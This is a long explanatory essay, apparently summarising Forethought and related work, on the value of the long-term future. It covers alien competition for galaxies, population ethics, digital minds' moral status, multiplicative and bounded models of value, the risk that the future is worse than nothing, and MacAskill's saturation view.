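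Neither side gives a civilisation a reason to delay expansion. Galaxies will move out of reach long before the universe is at its coldest, so even a civilisation that planned to stay dormant until then would have to collect its matter first. Bennett and colleagues add that a cooling universe makes even cold, inert matter worth controlling.

### If others are expanding too

The totals so far assume that nobody else wants the same galaxies. Ord estimates that a civilisation that exists now could compete for some of them if it is within about 33 billion light years of Earth. Astronomers have seen no sign of probes from other galaxies, which is some evidence that such neighbours are rare. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from 2.6 million galaxies, and that probes launched 5 billion years ago at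 99% of light speed could have reached it from 388 million.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) models "grabby" aliens, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. Its three parameters are how fast such civilisations expand, how often they appear, and how steeply their rate of appearance rises with time. The rate rises because evolution may have to pass through several very unlikely steps before it produces advanced life. But then most advanced life should arise much later than now, which makes humanity strangely early. Grabby aliens would explain this because once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise without seeing them, so a species that sees no aliens must have appeared before then.

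Neighbours like these would drastically shrink humanity's share. Suppose, for illustration, that the nearest ones are 2 billion light years away in every direction and begin expanding when humanity does, at the same speed. The borders would form halfway, a billion light years out, and humanity would get about 4.5 million galaxies instead of 20 billion. Delay would also lead to greater losses. If everyone travelled at close to the speed of light, each year humanity waited would bring the border about half a light year closer, a proportional loss roughly eight times Ord's figure. That is still less than two parts in a billion, so even small reductions in risk would be worth a long wait. Whether the moral value of the other galaxies would be lost depends on what the aliens did with them.

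*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that expanding civilisations would be easy to see, arguing that industry run by AIs could spread quietly. If so, an empty-looking sky is evidence only against conspicuous expansion. Ord describes how a civilisation could stay hidden by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until light from that activity can no longer escape the region the civilisation will eventually settle. Humanity might then not learn that its share of the reachable universe was small until its probes met another civilisation's.

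### Why first arrivals might keep what they claim

The same considerations apply to rivals from Earth. Forethought expects the first wave of settlement to capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, and thinks this could begin within years or decades if AI brings explosive industrial growth. Whoever launches first has an advantage that is hard to overcome, because rivals who launch later can never catch up unless their probes are faster. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a small faction could use this to escape, by sending a few probes so far and so fast that nobody could follow.

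Once settlers arrive, they may be hard to dislodge. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a defender can stockpile far more equipment at home than an attacker can ship across intergalactic space. Defenders could also threaten to destroy whatever an invader came for. In the long run, the expansion of space would carry rivals too far apart to reach each other.

The defender's advantage is not certain, however. A large attacker could summon forces from an ever wider region as its orders spread. Sandberg and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how the resources each side needs, and those it has, grow with distance. A defender's threat to destroy everything would not deter an attacker that wanted it destroyed, such as a civilisation trying to prevent suffering that its neighbour meant to maintain.

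If early claims hold, even people with no use for distant galaxies have a reason to take them. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a cautious civilisation sending out "police probes" that build nothing and only stop others from settling. Humanity loses about one part in 5 billion by waiting a year, but a group that waits a year while its rivals launch could lose almost everything. Rivals might therefore race and waste some of what they were racing for. Rules for sharing space would probably have to be in force before the first launch to have much effect.

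## How one moral mistake could cost most of the value

A civilisation could divide the reachable galaxies fairly and peacefully and still use them badly. Forethought argues that a single moral mistake could make a rich, contented society lose most of the value it could have achieved. More wealth would not correct the mistake, and people who already had nearly everything they wanted might never look for it.

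Societies have made mistakes on this scale before. For most of the time since farming began, people have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments. Prevailing beliefs upheld these practices, and sometimes even the victims did not see them as wrong. On most moral views, something comparable is happening today. People who believe abortion kills a person count more than 70 million deaths a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. People who care about animals count tens of billions living in misery on farms. Others point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases. If any of these views is correct, the world already falls far short of what its wealth allows.

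### How many beings should exist

Population ethics asks how to compare populations of different sizes. Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, quotes MacAskill's account of its history, in which the watershed came in 1984 with the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*. Forethought describes three kinds of view:

- Total view: the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing.
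- Critical-level view: each life adds its wellbeing minus a fixed positive amount, the critical level. A life below that level makes the world worse, even if the person living it is glad to be alive.
- Variable-value view: the value of a population depends on both its total and its average wellbeing.

If *wᵢ* is the lifetime wellbeing of person *i* and *c* is the critical level, then:

total value = Σ *wᵢ*

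critical-level value = Σ (*wᵢ* − *c*)

Suppose the same resources could support either a billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 2 each. On the total view, the small population is worth 100 billion and the large one 200 billion. On a critical-level view with the level set at 5, the small population is worth 95 billion and the large one minus 300 billion. Choosing the large population would therefore produce twice as much value as choosing the small one if the total view is right, but would make the world worse than an empty one if the critical-level view is right.

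The total view implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Many philosophers have treated this as a reason to reject the view. Hyde (2023) reports that MacAskill and more than two dozen others signed a statement arguing that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the field's central goal. Setting a critical level of welfare that a new life must exceed to make the world better avoids the conclusion, but it implies that adding some happy people makes the world worse.

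The length of lives matters too. A digital mind might run for an hour, enjoy its work and then shut down for good. A trillion such hours could be very valuable on the total view. On a critical-level view, each of these minds has lifetime wellbeing close to zero, so each subtracts nearly the whole critical level. Forethought suggests that one way to make sense of this is to read the critical-level view as the total view combined with a belief that death is bad in itself.

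Nobody living in a common-sense utopia would have reason to complain that it was too small, since more neighbours would not make them happier. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* suggests that the mistake of keeping the population too small might correct itself. If even a small group kept having more children than everyone else, or kept settling new places, its descendants would eventually make up much of the population. But this kind of growth favours whoever multiplies fastest, whether or not their lives are good.

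### What makes a life go well

Even people who agreed on how many beings to create could disagree about what to give them. Philosophers have three main accounts of wellbeing. Hedonists think it consists of good and bad experiences. Preference-satisfactionists think it consists of getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, which they think improve a life whether or not they make it more pleasant.

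The three accounts mostly support the same choices today. Money, health and education tend to make people happier, help them get what they want and give them access to the goods on most lists. Forethought points out that philosophers shaped all three accounts to fit the same familiar cases. Accounts that agree on those cases can still disagree about unfamiliar ones, and a civilisation that could design new minds would face cases very different from the familiar ones.

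A civilisation could fill galaxies with "happiness machines", minds in constant bliss that never learn anything, choose anything or meet anyone. A hedonist might consider this close to the best possible future, while an objective-list theorist might see almost nothing of value in it. Suppose the civilisation instead fills those galaxies with people who strive, make art and fall in love. If the hedonist is right, and a happiness machine produces as much pleasure as a person with a thousandth of the energy, it has lost 99.9% of the value it could have achieved. Engineers could also satisfy every preference with few resources, by creating beings that want only what they already have and feel very little.

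### Too few rights for digital minds, or too many

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital. They could reproduce much faster than humans, live in many more environments and travel between stars more easily. A mistake about how to treat them would therefore affect nearly everyone.

The law might treat digital minds as it treats software today and let their owners do whatever they liked with them. Some of these minds might suffer. Even if they all lived tolerable lives, they could be far worse off than they might have been, and most of the possible value would be missing. On some views, owning a being that matters morally is wrong even if it enjoys its work. And if shutting down such a mind counts as death, a society that constantly started and stopped them would cause death on an enormous scale.

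*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, describes two ways digital minds could have stronger moral claims than humans. Some could be "super-beneficiaries", which gain far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. More controversially, some could be "super-patients", whose interests deserve more weight because they have higher moral status. Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on super-beneficiaries, since a digital mind with the same moral status as a human could still have an extreme claim on resources if it benefited far more from them.

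Giving digital minds full equality also carries a risk. If they could vote, and a population of one million doubled every month, they would outnumber humans within 14 months and would then decide how society was run. Anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important might regard that future as an almost total loss, however well the digital majority lived. MacAskill thinks people are more likely to grant too few rights than too many, partly because AI companies profit from owning their systems and could train them not to ask for rights.

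Forethought lists many more ways to go wrong. A society might greatly underestimate how much suffering matters, and so tolerate some of it for the sake of freedom. It might ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. It might copy one excellent life over and over, when variety is part of what makes a world good. Or it might value later lives less simply because they are later. At a discount of 2% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one 400-millionth of a life today. If later lives matter just as much, a civilisation that discounted them in this way would use up its resources far too fast.

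Even a cautious choice can lose most of the value. Some environmentalists, and some people who care mainly about preventing suffering, would think it best to leave distant galaxies untouched. Someone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would think this wasted nearly all the potential value.

### Value as a product

To show how one flaw could do so much damage, Forethought models the value of a future as a product of separate factors. These might be population, wellbeing, the treatment of digital minds, and so on, each scored between 0 and 1:

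value = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

Forethought gives an example in which the future's value is the product of six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The product is only 0.021, even though the average, 0.78, looks like a success. Raising the five good scores to 1 would increase the value only to 0.03, whereas raising the bad one to 1 would increase it to 0.71.

A single problem can make an individual life much worse than it would otherwise be. Someone may have a good job, good friends and plenty of money, but also severe depression. Even if depression is their only major problem, their wellbeing may be much closer to an ordinary person's than to that of a healthy person with the same advantages.

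The model can also give a spread of possible futures. Suppose five independent factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, so the average value of a future is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. A value of only 0.034 puts a future in the top quarter, but reaching the top thousandth takes about 0.48.

A best feasible future, which is at the 99.99th percentile, has a value of about 0.64 in this model. Dividing by 0.64 rescales these values so that a best feasible future scores 1. This raises the average future to about 0.05. Only about one future in 160 scores above 0.5, which would make it mostly great.

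### What the model assumes

The factors may not be independent. A society that thinks carefully about population ethics would probably think carefully about digital minds too. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill considers the extreme case, in which all five factors always have the same score. The average value then rises from 1/32 to 1/6, even though no factor's average score is higher. He notes the awkward implication that one decision-maker who might get everything right could be better than many who would each get something different wrong. He says this argument needs careful handling, given the record of concentrated power.

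Multiplying the five scores is also an assumption. The table compares the original model with MacAskill's extreme case and with a version that averages the scores instead.

| How the five scores combine | Average value | Value of a best feasible future | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, always equal | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
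| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

Averaging the factors makes mostly-great futures the normal outcome, so the model supports Forethought's conclusion only if multiplying them is right. Multiplying is clearly right for some factors, such as the number of lives and the value of each, since a vast population is worth nothing if its lives are empty. It is less clear that variety should be multiplied in. Someone who values both happiness and variety could think that a universe of identical blissful lives has lost something important but is still very good. If no mistake could remove more than half the value, so that every score fell between 0.5 and 1, the average product of five independent factors would be about 0.24 instead of 0.03.

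The average value also depends on the number of factors. With 20 independent factors, it would be about one in a million. But nothing determines how finely to divide the issues. Splitting "treatment of digital minds" into "welfare" and "political rights", each with its own independent score, would halve the average without changing anything about the world. The model is therefore more useful for illustrating that value could be fragile than for estimating how fragile it is. It also leaves out any deliberate effort to find and bring about the best future, which could make good scores much more likely.

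Forethought suggests a psychological reason why great futures seem easier to reach than this argument implies. People often think their lives would be nearly perfect if they could solve one problem, and once they have solved it, they notice the next. They may imagine future societies the same way, by removing the worst flaws of the present and assuming that little else could improve. But people who get used to good things can also undervalue them, so this habit does not prove that common-sense utopia deserves a low score.

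### Whether the future could be worse than nothing

A product of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be negative, so the model cannot represent futures worse than extinction. Replacing the 0.03 in the six-score example with −0.5, to represent lives that contain more suffering than happiness, changes the value from 0.021 to −0.35. The high scores now make the outcome worse, because a large and efficient civilisation can produce more misery. Allowing every score to be negative would not fix the model, since two negative scores would multiply to a positive value.

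Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) accepts that preventing astronomical amounts of suffering might be the top priority under some values.

Other writers doubt that the future will be good even on average. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) collects arguments on both sides. On the pessimistic side, humans have a long record of harming those who cannot resist, and the future may contain huge numbers of small, strange minds with no political power. Evolution has arguably produced more suffering than happiness in wild animals, and competition between digital minds might do the same. Groups might also use suffering as a weapon, for example by threatening to torture simulated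 copies of a rival's people unless the rival hands over territory.

Anthis scored each argument, then used several methods to combine these scores and other people's. About 30% of the totals were highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive. These percentages are not the probabilities of each kind of future, and Anthis warns readers to be very skeptical of them.

The value of a future depends heavily on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. If a future contains 999 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, someone who weighs the two equally would judge it good on balance, but someone who gives suffering more than 999 times the weight would judge it bad. Some philosophers hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Others think that creating miserable people makes the world worse but creating happy people does not make it better.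 On either view, the expansion of a vast civilisation could make the future much worse but could do little to improve it.

The main reply, from Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, is that powerful future agents will probably value some of what people value now, or things people are now indifferent to. It would be a strange coincidence if they wanted exactly what people now think is bad. A world shaped by their wishes should therefore contain more good than bad.

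A superintelligence could probably supply meat without animals, so harm that is only a side effect should become easier to avoid. This weakens the apparent counterexample of factory farming, in which people who only wanted cheap meat have caused enormous suffering. Anthis grants that technology may end factory farming, but expects some people to want things that involve suffering directly, such as revenge, cruel entertainment or experiments on conscious minds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's reply is strongest against accidental harm and weaker against deliberate harm, such as threats and cruelty.

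Whether it would be good for today's world to spread into space may depend on how much weight small animals get. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled a future in which humans, farmed animals and wild animals all spread to other planets. The result was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons. It was negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more relative weight. They have little confidence in the model's other assumptions and say that changing those could also reverse the result.

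One argument for prioritizing survival is that better-informed descendants could then decide whether to expand. Brauner and Grosse-Holz see only a small benefit in this, because in most of the worst futures, indifferent or malicious agents make that decision. Anthis objects that the argument for deferring to descendants is circular, since it assumes they will choose well, which is the point in dispute.

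Parfit considered the same question at the end of the last book he published in his lifetime. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes Parfit's discussion as brief and inconclusive, but says he leaned towards thinking that the good would outweigh the bad. Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* argues that the value of the future may have no average. If extreme outcomes are likely enough relative to their size, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability has no definite total. *F* would then be undefined for moral views that simply add up value, and those views would need another rule for comparing risky choices.

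If *F* exists and is negative, making survival more likely lowers the expected value of the future. For example, with *S* at 0.8 and *F* at −0.1, guaranteeing survival would lower the expected value from −0.08 to −0.10. Brauner and Grosse-Holz still favour reducing the risk of extinction, partly because aliens or an uncontrolled AI might otherwise fill the universe with something worse, and partly because much of the work to reduce that risk also promotes peace and cooperation. Anthis would move resources from preventing extinction to improving the lives of future beings. MacAskill recommends something similar, on the assumption that *F* is positive but small.

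## How value grows with resources on different moral views

Common-sense utopia scores close to zero only if a billion times the resources could produce roughly a billion times the value. On a linear view they could, because twice the resources, used equally well, give twice the value. On a bounded view, value has a ceiling, and a small civilisation might already be close to it.

Forethought sorts moral views by how hard they are to satisfy. On a "fussy" view, only a narrow range of futures is mostly great. If people survived but tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes, they would have, say, less than a 1% chance of reaching such a future. On an "easygoing" view, many likely futures are mostly great, so anyone who holds that view has much less reason to worry about what happens after a superintelligence is safe.

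### Linear views

On a linear view, each region of space adds to the total value independently of the others. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a civilisation that made perfect use of every galaxy it settled would need to settle more than half of the reachable galaxies for a mostly-great future.

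Perfect use is itself a demanding condition. On any linear view, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resource, and the best possible future repeats that arrangement as many times as resources allow. Forethought suggests that the arrangement might be as large as a planet with a long history, or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

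The share of possible value a civilisation achieves depends heavily on how much worse typical uses of its resources are than the best use. If a typical use were half as good as the best, a civilisation that put every galaxy to typical uses would still achieve half of the possible value. If a typical use were a thousandth as good, a civilisation that gave a tenth of its galaxies to the best use and the rest to typical ones would achieve only about 10%.

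Forethought expects the gap to be large, because it thinks value per unit of resource is "fat-tailed", with a few uses far better than nearly all the rest. Wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries all follow this pattern. Some experiences also seem worth vastly more than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the bliss that came with his epilepsy. Forethought doubts that either man would have made the trade, but points out that the two men's brains were very similar and that other kinds of mind might have much better experiences.

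Survey evidence for this is thin. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) describes a pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. It asked people how many times more intense their most intense pleasure was than their second most intense, and asked the same about pain. After excluding 13 responses that seemed to come from bots or people who were not trying, the researchers had 97. The median answer was two for both. They argue that a few more gaps of that size would make the strongest human experiences at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest.

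Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this support tentative. About a dozen people scored their second most intense experience above their most intense one, and others may have exaggerated. The top two pleasures averaged 9.3 and 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is much less than a twofold difference. The survey also measured the intensity people remembered, while Forethought's argument depends on how much value each unit of matter or energy would produce in minds that nobody has built.

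Forethought adds that uncertainty alone is enough to make the expected distribution fat-tailed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best use is a million times as good as a typical one, and a 90% chance that it is only twice as good. The average ratio is then about 100,000. This is a reason to think that most of what is at stake lies in the extreme case, but there is still a 90% chance that typical uses achieve half the possible value.

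Extra galaxies might bring diminishing returns in practice even on a view that simply adds up happiness. If physics allowed some way of creating infinite value, for example, a civilisation would try the most promising methods first, and each further galaxy would add less to its chance of success. Forethought replies that the civilisation would still have to aim at something very specific and unusual, so the view would remain fussy.

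### Tiny chances of enormous value

The most common objection to linear views is that they are fanatical, because they rank tiny chances of vast futures above guaranteed good ones. Forethought compares a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If common-sense utopia occupies one star system out of the 10²² within reach, the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as valuable as the guarantee on a linear view.

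Someone with a linear view could still refuse this gamble because they think risking everyone's lives is wrong. But many people find the ranking itself absurd, and a ceiling on value would remove it.

Ceilings have odd implications too. Suppose a civilisation is guaranteed a very good outcome, but can swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much wellbeing and a 0.1% chance of nothing. The swap looks attractive, and so does the next one, to a 99.8% chance of a hundred times as much. After 50,000 such swaps, the civilisation has about two chances in 10²² of an unimaginably large reward, and otherwise gets nothing.

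Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of risky choices has one of three unattractive features. "Reckless" theories give up any guaranteed good for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. "Timid" theories sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories reject transitivity, so they can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. A linear view combined with maximising expected value is reckless, while bounded views are timid.

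*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) suggests that people can stop using formal decision theory where it leads to paradox, since they managed without it for most of history. This avoids the three-way choice, but people deciding between a small safe future and a vast risky one would need some other way to compare them.

### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

Forethought thinks it most natural to apply the ceiling on value to the universe as a whole, including any aliens. Surprisingly, humanity should then act almost exactly as if value were linear in resources.

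This is because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. Suppose the rest of the universe already contains a million times as much good as humanity could add. Humanity's entire contribution then covers a very short stretch of the curve, so half the contribution produces half the gain, to within about one part in a million. The ceiling makes all of humanity's possible contributions less valuable, but it hardly changes their relative values.

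Something similar happens with views that do not add up value at all. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, studied what happens to such views when there is a large "background population" that a choice does not affect. One example is average utilitarianism, which judges a world by the average wellbeing of everyone in it. If *N* beings with average wellbeing *a* already exist, adding *n* beings with wellbeing *w* changes the average by:

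*n*(*w* − *a*) / (*N* + *n*)

When the background population *N* is far larger than the number of beings added, *n*, the change in average wellbeing is almost exactly proportional to *n*. Adding a million beings with a wellbeing of 60 to a trillion with an average of 50 raises the average by 0.00001, and adding two million raises it by about twice that. In such cases, average utilitarianism works like a critical-level view whose critical level is the average wellbeing of the background population.

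This argument depends on the background population being much larger than anything humanity could create. Tarsney and Thomas argue that it is at least much larger than the present human population, since Earth has long been home to trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals. But these animals would be far outnumbered by the 10⁴⁷ digital minds that the reachable universe might support, so for a civilisation on that scale the argument works only if there are huge numbers of aliens. Forethought thinks they very likely exist, because leading cosmological theories make the whole universe far larger than the part astronomers can see, and perhaps infinite. If humanity is alone, a ceiling on the universe's total value would directly limit the value of what humanity does.

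### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

A bounded view can also apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes, so that any value aliens create doesn't count toward it. If the ceiling is low enough, a common-sense utopia could achieve more than half of the maximum value. Whether larger futures do well then depends on how the view combines good and bad.

Suppose that *x* star systems full of good lives have the value *v*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*), and that *x* star systems full of bad lives have the same value with a minus sign. One good star system, roughly a common-sense utopia, is then exactly halfway to the ceiling of 1. With *g* good star systems and *b* bad ones, there are two ways to get a total:

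summed separately: *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*)

summed together: *v*(*g* − *b*)

Summing separately applies the curve to the good and the bad before combining them, while summing together subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the curve once. The table compares both methods with a linear view, using rounded figures and assuming that every good star system is as good as possible.

| Use of the 10²² star systems | Linear | Ceiling, summed separately | Ceiling, summed together |
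|---|---|---|---|
| One good, the rest empty | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All good except one bad | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All good except nine bad | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 60% good, 40% bad | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Good and bad equal, plus one extra good | 10⁻²² | 0 | 0.5 |

If a view caps the value of good lives and adds up good and bad lives separately, one bad star system in 10²² cancels half the value of an otherwise perfect universe. The same share of the world's present wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, would be a few millionths of a cent. Near the cap, further good lives add almost nothing, but the first bad ones count in full. If suffering matters more than happiness, or has no limit to how bad it can get, even less of it is enough to cancel half the value. Such a view is almost impossible to satisfy in a large society, even though a small, kind one could satisfy it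 easily.

Summing goods and bads together gives the only clearly easygoing view Forethought finds. On this view, a civilisation could fill 40% of its star systems with misery and still achieve nearly the maximum value. But the view also has a "scale tipping" problem, shown in the last row. If good and bad exactly balance across millions of galaxies, the future is worth no more than extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star, a tiny change at that scale, brings it to the threshold of a mostly-great future.

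The easygoing view may also favour extinction. If there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad, the worst feasible future might be 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. A 0.01% chance of the worst future would then cancel out a near-certainty of the best.

Measuring only the difference humanity makes causes a separate problem. Suppose aliens have produced either nothing or 10 units of value, with equal probability. Humanity could add 1 unit in either case, leaving the universe with 1 or 11. Or it could follow a riskier plan that adds 12 units if the aliens produced nothing and removes 8 if they produced 10, leaving the universe with 12 or 2. The riskier plan gives the universe better prospects, since an equal chance of 2 or 12 is better than an equal chance of 1 or 11. But on the curve above, the safe plan scores 0.5 and the riskier one only about 0.02, because the view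 counts humanity's contribution rather than the total value in the universe.

Forethought concludes that easygoing views are a small share of the possible views and not very plausible. These views do have flaws, but counting kinds of view does not show how likely each one is to be right. Someone very confident that common-sense utopia is a great future could take the table as evidence that some easygoing view must be correct, and accept scale tipping as a drawback of that view. Every view in the table has at least one implication that most people would find hard to believe.

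### Choosing when unsure which view is right

Few people are certain how value grows with resources. Forethought works through an example in which someone gives a one-third probability to each of three views. The first is unbounded and linear in both good and bad. The other two sum good and bad and have the same ceiling on how good things can get, but only one of them also has a floor on how bad things can get.

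| View | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Ceiling and floor | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Ceiling only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

Averaging the three views gives common-sense utopia a value of about 0.53, which makes it a mostly-great future.

The result depends on the arbitrary choice to set the best feasible future to 1 in every row. This choice assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Each view's numbers describe only how futures compare with one another on that view, so they could be rescaled without changing their meaning, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

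Forethought compares two policies to show how much this matters. The safe policy gives a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious policy gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The next table shows their scores, using the figures above and treating dystopia as the worst feasible future. Extinction is 0 in every row, but the rows use different units.

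| What the three views are assumed to agree on | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The typical spread of value between futures | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
| Whatever each pair of views seems to share | 168 | 1,667 |

The ranking in the third row is Forethought's own result. The method used in that row adjusts the moral views so that each one's values vary by the same amount across a representative set of futures.

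The last row builds a common scale from pairs of views. Suffering can be bad without limit on both the unbounded and ceiling-only views, so it is natural to assume that the worst future is equally bad on both. The second assumption is that the best future is equally good on the two views with ceilings. Together, these assumptions make the best future 10,000 times as important on the unbounded view as on the others, so the unbounded view dominates and favours the ambitious option.

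Forethought rejects the methods in the first two rows because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. That made the best feasible future far better on the unbounded view, so anyone who fixed that future's value at 1 would have had to shrink the value of everything smaller. In choices about a single city or planet, the unbounded view would have counted for less than a billionth as much as before. It seems absurd that discovering more galaxies should make people almost ignore the view on which those galaxies matter most.

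On both remaining methods, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on either view with a ceiling. Forethought infers that the unbounded view should determine most choices between futures better than extinction, which makes the combined view fussy too. But it also describes a way to resist this conclusion. Before learning what the world was like, supporters of an unbounded view would have agreed to give up nearly all their influence in a world like ours in exchange for more influence in worlds where vastly more value was possible. Forethought calls these comparisons "very thorny" and avoids strong conclusions, and its two preferred methods rank the two options differently.

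### Views that do not fit the scale

All of these calculations assume completeness, which Forethought calls a very substantive assumption. Someone might think that a small society living in harmony with nature and a civilisation of ten billion galaxies are good in such different ways that neither is better, but they are not equal either. If many comparisons are like this, the small society has no definite score, and the claim that it loses nearly all the possible value is neither true nor false. The problem would be smaller on a view where only a few pairs of outcomes are incomparable, and some incomplete views still allow meaningful ratios between the outcomes that are comparable.

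Other people are satisficers, who hold that an outcome only needs to be good enough. As a rule about choice, satisficing is compatible with a linear view of value. A satisficer can agree that a civilisation of ten billion galaxies would be vastly better than common-sense utopia and still deny that anyone has a duty to build it. As a claim about value, satisficing means that extra good adds nothing beyond some point. This is a bounded view, so its holders face the same choice between summing good and bad separately or together.

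Some moral views accept that outcomes can be better for someone, and that acts can be right or wrong, but deny that one future can be better than another overall. MacAskill accepts that his argument might be of little interest to somebody who thinks this. He suspects that they would still need a substitute for overall goodness, if only to explain why a trillion tortured people would be worse than a billion slightly unhappy ones. But a substitute that handles such clear cases may only rank futures, without measuring how much better one is than another. It could then rank common-sense utopia below the best feasible future without implying that it is only a billionth as good.

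### The saturation view

Most of the views above treat a billion identical lives as no worse than a billion different ones. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, MacAskill argues that nearly all standard theories therefore recommend a monoculture, which means finding the life that produces the most wellbeing per unit of resource and copying it as many times as possible.

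He shows this with two principles that most theories accept. In a world of very different, excellent lives, raising everyone to the level of the best-off person would be an improvement, since some people gain and nobody loses. The improved world has the same levels of wellbeing as a world of identical copies of that best-off person. If only levels of wellbeing matter, those two worlds are equally good, so the world of copies is better than the original, varied world.

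MacAskill thinks the varied world is better. In his alternative view, all possible kinds of experience are arranged like a colour wheel in the dark, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and those nearby, but a spot gains less light the brighter it already is, and no spot can exceed a maximum brightness. Bad experiences form a separate pattern. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

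A toy version has nine spots in a three-by-three grid. Each life spreads its wellbeing equally over its own spot and the adjacent ones. A spot that receives *x* units of wellbeing has a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1), and the world's value is the total brightness. Copies of a single type can light at most six spots, so their value stays below 6, while a varied population can approach 9. If one type next to the centre receives 60 units of wellbeing, the world has a value of about 5.5. Ten times as much wellbeing raises this only to 5.9, but dividing the original 60 units equally between the four corner types gives 7.6.

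The same thing would happen to a civilisation that filled space with copies of one good thing, but only at an enormous scale. MacAskill expects value to be nearly linear until there are huge numbers of near-duplicates. In his example, it takes 10³⁶ copies of one type to get halfway to its ceiling. By Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ minds per star, an average galaxy could run about 5 × 10³⁶ copies. On the toy version's curve, the first galaxy would then supply about 83% of all the value this type could produce, and the other 20 billion galaxies would add the remaining 17%. The threshold and the curve are only illustrations, so copying could stop being worthwhile much earlier or later.

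A ceiling like this avoids fanaticism and gives a reason to refuse the chain of 50,000 swaps. Eventually, ten times as much wellbeing could come only from near-copies of what already exists in abundance, and the gain would no longer justify the risk.

The saturation view is still not easygoing. In *The saturation view some responses*, MacAskill says it makes a near-best future a very narrow target. A universe of joyful and highly varied lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all of them descended from human ways of living and other kinds of valuable life never existed. Common-sense utopia would presumably do badly too, because it is small and mostly human.

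Some critics think that copies of the best life would be best. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from identical lives to varied ones makes particular people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replies that the same objection would rule out any value in art or nature beyond their effects on wellbeing. He also thinks that most people, if choosing a very long life for themselves, would prefer many wonderful experiences to the single best one repeated for ever, even if they could never get bored. One reader disagrees, saying he would choose the best experience again if he had no memory of it. The analogy also persuades only people who think that one long life is a good model for a universe of separate ones.

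A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why there should be a ceiling, when the value of similar lives could keep growing without limit but more and more slowly. Without a ceiling, though, large enough numbers of barely good lives could again outweigh any utopia. MacAskill admits that he chose some of the view's structure to avoid results like this.

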